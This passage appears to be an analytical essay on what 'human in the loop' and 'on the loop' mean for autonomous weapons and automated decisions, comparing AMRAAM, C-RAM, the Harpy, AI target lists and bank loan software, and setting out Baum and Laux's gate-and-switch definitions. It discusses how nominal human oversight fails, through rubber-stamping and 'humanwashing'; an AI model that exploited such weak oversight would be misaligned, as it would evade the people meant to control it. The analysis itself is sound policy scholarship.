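Chapa's main example is AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that American fighters have carried since 1991. The pilot's radar shows an aircraft as a track, and the pilot establishes that the track is hostile and releases the missile. AMRAAM flies to a volume of sky fixed in advance, switches on its own radar, picks up the track, calculates the best course to intercept it and destroys it. As with earlier self-steering missiles, the human is out of the loop for the steering and in it for the decision to fire. Chapa concludes that the label is ambiguous unless the speaker defines the loop, which most speakers don't.

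DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control. When Mitsubishi introduced it in 1992, the system only warned of objects ahead, but modern versions slow the car or brake. A driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop of driving but on the loop of the narrower process of keeping the right distance from the car in front.

The Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, which will fly alongside a crewed fighter, are a harder case. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2022 the pilot would be "calling plays". DiNapoli asks whether anyone would say that a football coach who calls a play is in the play. If the wingman breaks off to attack something that threatens the pilot, the pilot's instruction may not have covered that attack.

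Most of this ambiguity goes away when the speaker names the action. Loop language can then be useful, just as "upstream" is useful once someone names a place on the river. But officials rarely name the action, and they can pick whichever loop sounds best. The former judge James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop because somebody wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Since this is true of every weapon, his argument doesn't help anyone choose between them.

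### Asleep at the switch

DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum standard for the human's part. He thinks they apply whether or not the person is awake, and that a "warm body", one of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list, counts as much as someone who catches errors. He quotes a former C-RAM operator who described pressing a button to authorise the system to track, target and destroy a shell, and thought this was close to the limit of human reaction time.

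Wilson and colleagues call the abuse of the phrase "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and think the law encourages it. Some rights under EU data protection law, for example, apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so an organisation can gain by describing a nominal reviewer as a human in the loop.

They also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it when the person was better. If that holds outside the studies, better software could make the human reviewer less useful. But a combination that does worse than its better member can still beat the other one, and accuracy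 is only one reason to involve a person.

Wilson and colleagues object to companies and ministries that offer the label as their whole safeguard. A defender could reply that a label does not have to include a standard of quality. "Driver" doesn't mean "good driver", and governments set driving tests separately. That reply works if the law does set a test, but not when the label is the only safeguard.

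### Design and testing

People who talk about the loop usually mean the moment of use, and DiNapoli thinks this hides the people who designed and tested the system. One of his examples is the Navy's punishment of the John S. McCain's crew. He proposes looking for human control in design and testing, in operation, and in supervision, and argues that less control in one requires more in another.

DiNapoli compares this to a father walking in a park with his own four-year-old and a neighbour's. The father has taught his own child to stop at the road, so he only has to tell her. He hasn't taught the neighbour's child, so he hurries ahead in case he has to grab that child's hand. DiNapoli thinks designers and testers shape a machine in the same way before anyone uses it.

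Upstream control also affects who is to blame. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If several men nearby wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with the people who built or tested the drone. The commander would be described as "in the loop" in both cases.

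However, the International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its target. The father is also standing by the road, whereas an engineer has to write rules for places she will never see. DiNapoli's broad view, like Ekelhof's, could also be too permissive. He considers control of a system meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", and this test may be as easy to pass as Baker's.

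DiNapoli's demand for understanding is much stricter. He imagines an analyst who uses an AI program to produce a list of ten priority targets. He thinks nobody has meaningful control if the developers don't understand how the program produces the list, however carefully the analyst writes her instructions. Developers don't fully understand how large language models work, so this demand could rule out most of these models. He softens it by accepting that extensive testing can supply understanding, just as Kepler accurately described the planets' motion long before Newton explained it.

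### Starting from the machine

Chapa thinks a more fundamental problem is that describing a person by her place in a machine's control loop assumes that the machine's task comes first. He would define the human's task and then ask where a machine can help. Shneiderman had already tried to reverse the phrase by speaking of computers in the loop. Wilson and colleagues reject that version too, because it keeps the loop and still reduces many ways of working together to a position in it.

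The wording by itself changes little. The invented gun fires the same way whether we say the operator is in its loop or it is in hers. But the order in which designers ask their questions can matter. Designers who start with the officer deciding whether to bomb the warehouse near the port would ask what she needs to know, and would probably give her a recent photograph and the date of the database entry. If they start with software that ranks targets and then ask where to put the human, they are more likely to give her a button marked "approve".

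### Constant oversight

Horowitz objects that loop language suggests continuous human oversight, which even ordinary weapons do not have. He imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, used where enemy jamming has cut off communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. Nobody can overrule it as it searches for a target, recognises one and destroys it. Horowitz says this is like firing an AMRAAM, except that the seeker is smarter.

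But the AMRAAM pilot in Chapa's account chose a particular aircraft, while nobody chose the one that Horowitz's missile finds. Under the Pentagon's definitions, Horowitz's missile would probably be autonomous and AMRAAM semi-autonomous. Horowitz would like officials to say "always a human responsible", which is true of both missiles and of the Harpy.

He is right that many listeners hear a promise of supervision, but the published definitions of "in the loop" require a human command, not continued watching afterwards. "On the loop" does imply watching, and critics have made this complaint about it for longer. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that supervisors get bored, that remote links add delays, and that no one person can oversee a system's data, code and sensors. They accuse policymakers of adopting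 "on the loop" to move humans further from the machine. They also say the older term, "in the loop", required a human who could halt the system. Most other writers would call that person "on the loop", so even critics of the terms use them differently.

Official standards already avoid the word "loop". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Senate committee's draft uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which is close to Horowitz's formula. But the draft also requires methods for intervening in or terminating an engagement, which, read literally, would exclude Horowitz's missile.

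### Being informed and being in control

Wilson and colleagues think people have confused the everyday sense of being in the loop, which is receiving information, with the engineer's control loop. Suppose a bank notifies a loan officer of every refusal its software issues but gives her no way to change one. She is in the loop in the everyday sense, but out of it as the term is used in the weapons debate. A customer who reads that the bank keeps "a human in the loop" cannot tell which sense the bank means, even if it names the process.

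Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that most decision systems contain no loop. A control loop returns to where it began, but a decision program draws on data from many sources and does not normally send its result back to them. They accept that a loop exists when people repeatedly correct a program that is still learning, but the purpose of that loop is to improve the program, not to oversee it.

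Wilson and colleagues' argument fits a loan decision better than an air strike. The last step of the American targeting sequence is to assess the damage, which can lead to another strike. This feedback is slow and sometimes never arrives, but it makes an air strike more like a control loop than they allow for decision systems in general.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux, a philosopher and a legal scholar, want to repair the terms instead of dropping them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, they define them by cause and effect:

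* A person is **in the loop** of a process if the process cannot produce any output without her contribution. She works like a gate.
* A person is **on the loop** if the process produces outputs by itself, but she can prevent, change or override them. She works like a switch.

Levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale fall on either side of this line. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as one more increment, although the human's role changes in kind.

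Under these definitions, a compulsory signature makes the signer a gate, however little thought she gives it. A person who watches and does nothing has not caused an output that would have happened anyway, although she would have stopped a bad one. If she steps in, she is necessary for that result. Suppose the invented gun picks out 100 tracks and the operator stops it from firing at three. On countdown, she was necessary for those three outcomes, whereas on approval no shot at any of the 100 could have happened without her.

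Baum and Laux then divide the people on the loop by when they can act. The examples use Maria's bank.

| Mode | When the human acts | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Before the output takes effect | An officer can cancel a refusal within 24 hours |
| Asynchronous | Afterwards, to change later outputs | An officer checks a sample each month and adjusts the scoring |
| Anticipatory | Beforehand, by setting limits that she can later revise | A manager forbids automatic refusals of loans above £5,000 |

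A review is still synchronous if the bank holds a week's refusals until someone has reviewed the batch, because the length of the delay does not matter. Only synchronous control can save an individual applicant from a mistake. Anticipatory control differs from ordinary design because it applies to a system in use, concerns a particular setting, and can change as people see how the system behaves.

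One person can have several of these roles. In Baum and Laux's example, a car may need its driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose a route that she can override, and brake in an emergency too quickly for her to react. She is in the loop for the lane change and synchronously on the loop for the route. If she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, she is also on the loop for braking, in the anticipatory mode.

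This last mode broadens the term considerably. A commander who limits a Harpy to one valley and two hours, and revises the limits after each mission, might be on the loop by this definition. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, she would be out of the loop because she cannot override the weapon.

Baum and Laux treat how a person forms a judgment as separate from whether she is in or on the loop. They call an arrangement complementary when she can still reach a view without the system, as a judge who reads a computer's risk score can from the case file. In a hybrid arrangement, she could not form the same judgment without the system, as with a surgeon who sees tissue through a computer-generated overlay. A hybrid supervisor is a particular worry because she has learned to identify danger the way the system does, which makes it harder for her to notice when the system is wrong.

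Baum and Laux distinguish being on the loop from overseeing. An overseer must be prepared, able to monitor the system, and able to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves every decision without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. A well-prepared supervisor may protect people better without approving any decisions. If the same person has to approve decisions and oversee the system, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer higher up, or having the system flag where that person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

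Applied to AMRAAM, the definitions give three answers:

| Process | Who has a role | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to attack this track | The pilot, whose release of the missile is necessary | In the loop |
| Choosing the course to the target | Nobody in flight; engineers who revise the software between missions | On the loop, anticipatory |
| Deciding which object the missile's radar picks up | Nobody in flight; the pilot only chose where to send it | Out of the loop for the pilot |

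A squadron that studies its launches and changes its firing procedures would be on the loop asynchronously. If the target is too far away to see, the pilot's judgment is hybrid, because she knows the target only through her instruments.

If the process is the whole attack, from launch to impact, a pilot who fires an AMRAAM is in the loop because nothing happens unless she fires. By the same reasoning, so is a soldier who launches a Harpy. Baum and Laux limit their definitions to the time when a system is running, but the label then depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the missile, the launch happens before it runs, and if the system is the aircraft and its missile together, the launch happens while it is running. They acknowledge that the label depends on how one defines the process. To separate AMRAAM from the Harpy, somebody has to decide that the relevant process is choosing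 the individual target.

An example from Tan shows why that choice is useful. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones look for them one by one. The commander was in the loop for the attack on the formation. She was in the loop for the attack on a lone tank two kilometres away only if it was one of those she approved, and the drones may be unable to identify it.

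### Three weapons and the four questions

| | AMRAAM | C-RAM | Recommended target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual label | In the loop for the attack | In or on, depending on the account | In the loop |
| When can the human act? | Until she fires | For perhaps half a second | For as long as her commanders allow |
| What does she know? | What the radar shows, and other evidence that the aircraft is hostile | That the system has detected something incoming | What the software displays, some of it possibly years old |
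| What can she stop? | The launch, but not the missile | The gun, if she reacts in time | Any strike on the list |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The pilot, and the commander who set the rules for firing | Mainly the commander who switched it on and the engineers who set its criteria | The approving officer, the analysts, and whoever chose the cut-off score |

The term "in the loop" covers both the AMRAAM pilot and the officer with the target list, although the ages of their information are very different. Suppose the pilot fires at an aircraft 40 kilometres away. The missile averages 1,000 metres per second and the target approaches at 300, so they meet after about 31 seconds. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second would cover almost 8 kilometres in that time, which is far enough to matter in crowded airspace. The label on the warehouse near the port was two years old. The officer could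 have spent an hour on it and still approved the wrong building, because she lacked recent information.

The labels also make C-RAM look the most worrying of the three, since its operator has almost no time and may be only on the loop. But C-RAM targets objects that move like rockets and shells, which few civilian objects do, while a target list can include any building in a country. Someone who ranked the three by label would probably inspect the list last, but the strike on the school in Minab is a good reason to inspect it first.

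### Command and override in 2012

Baum and Laux write that the spatial metaphor hides more than it reveals, because it describes where a person is and not what she does. This is true of the words "in" and "on", but much less true of Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, which do not mention a position. An in-the-loop weapon uses force "only with a human command", and a person on the loop "can override" the weapon. Command and override are close to Baum and Laux's gate and switch, and Baum and Laux describe their own work as sharpening the older weapons vocabulary.

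The 2012 definitions, which DiNapoli quotes in his notes, contradict his claim that it makes no difference whether the human is awake. A weapon that needs a command will not fire while its operator sleeps. A sleeping supervisor is not overseeing the weapon, although she might still count as able to override it.

His criticism fits later definitions better. Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, deliberately including people whom others would place on the loop. The European expert group's definition requires only the ability to intervene. The metaphor probably contributed to this drift, since a reader who has never seen the 2012 definitions will naturally guess that "in the loop" means "involved". The definitions still omit timing, information and responsibility, and renaming the terms would not fix that.

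### What the terms are good for

DiNapoli concedes that the loop is appealing because it is a simple way to describe the relation between people and automated processes. Few members of the public would have the patience for an explanation of necessary causes. Annett and Giordano, who fear that people are losing control of military decisions, still use the decision loop to describe that loss.

Tan describes how the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", because they can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must decide whether to attack each target, which puts the human "in the loop". These short terms convey a large difference in how an army uses the same drone. Tan also warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a buyer needs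 terms that are easy to check.

Whether a human is "in the loop" is fairly easy to check. An inspector can put a target in front of a drone, leave the controls alone and wait. If the drone attacks, its human operator is not in the loop. There is no such test for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and requiring "a human responsible for the use of force" excludes no weapon. This matters most to people who want a ban, because governments need to be able to recognise when someone breaks it.

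DiNapoli prefers a flexible standard and compares meaningful human control to the "reasonable person" of accident law. He adds that the law of war already contains vague duties, like the duty to take all feasible precautions. But judges have defined the reasonable person through many cases, and courts rarely hear cases about how much control a weapon's operator had.

The line has its own weaknesses. An inspector would have to test every mode, and a software update could change the result the next day. Phalanx in automatic mode would fail, so a ban that used the line would need an exception for such defences. A system would pass even if its operator pressed a button whenever a light came on, as in Article 36's example. A treaty could therefore use "in the loop" as a minimum and state separately how much time and information the person must have. The 2022 nuclear review does something similar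 by adding statements about warning sensors and time to deliberate to its own "in the loop" promise.
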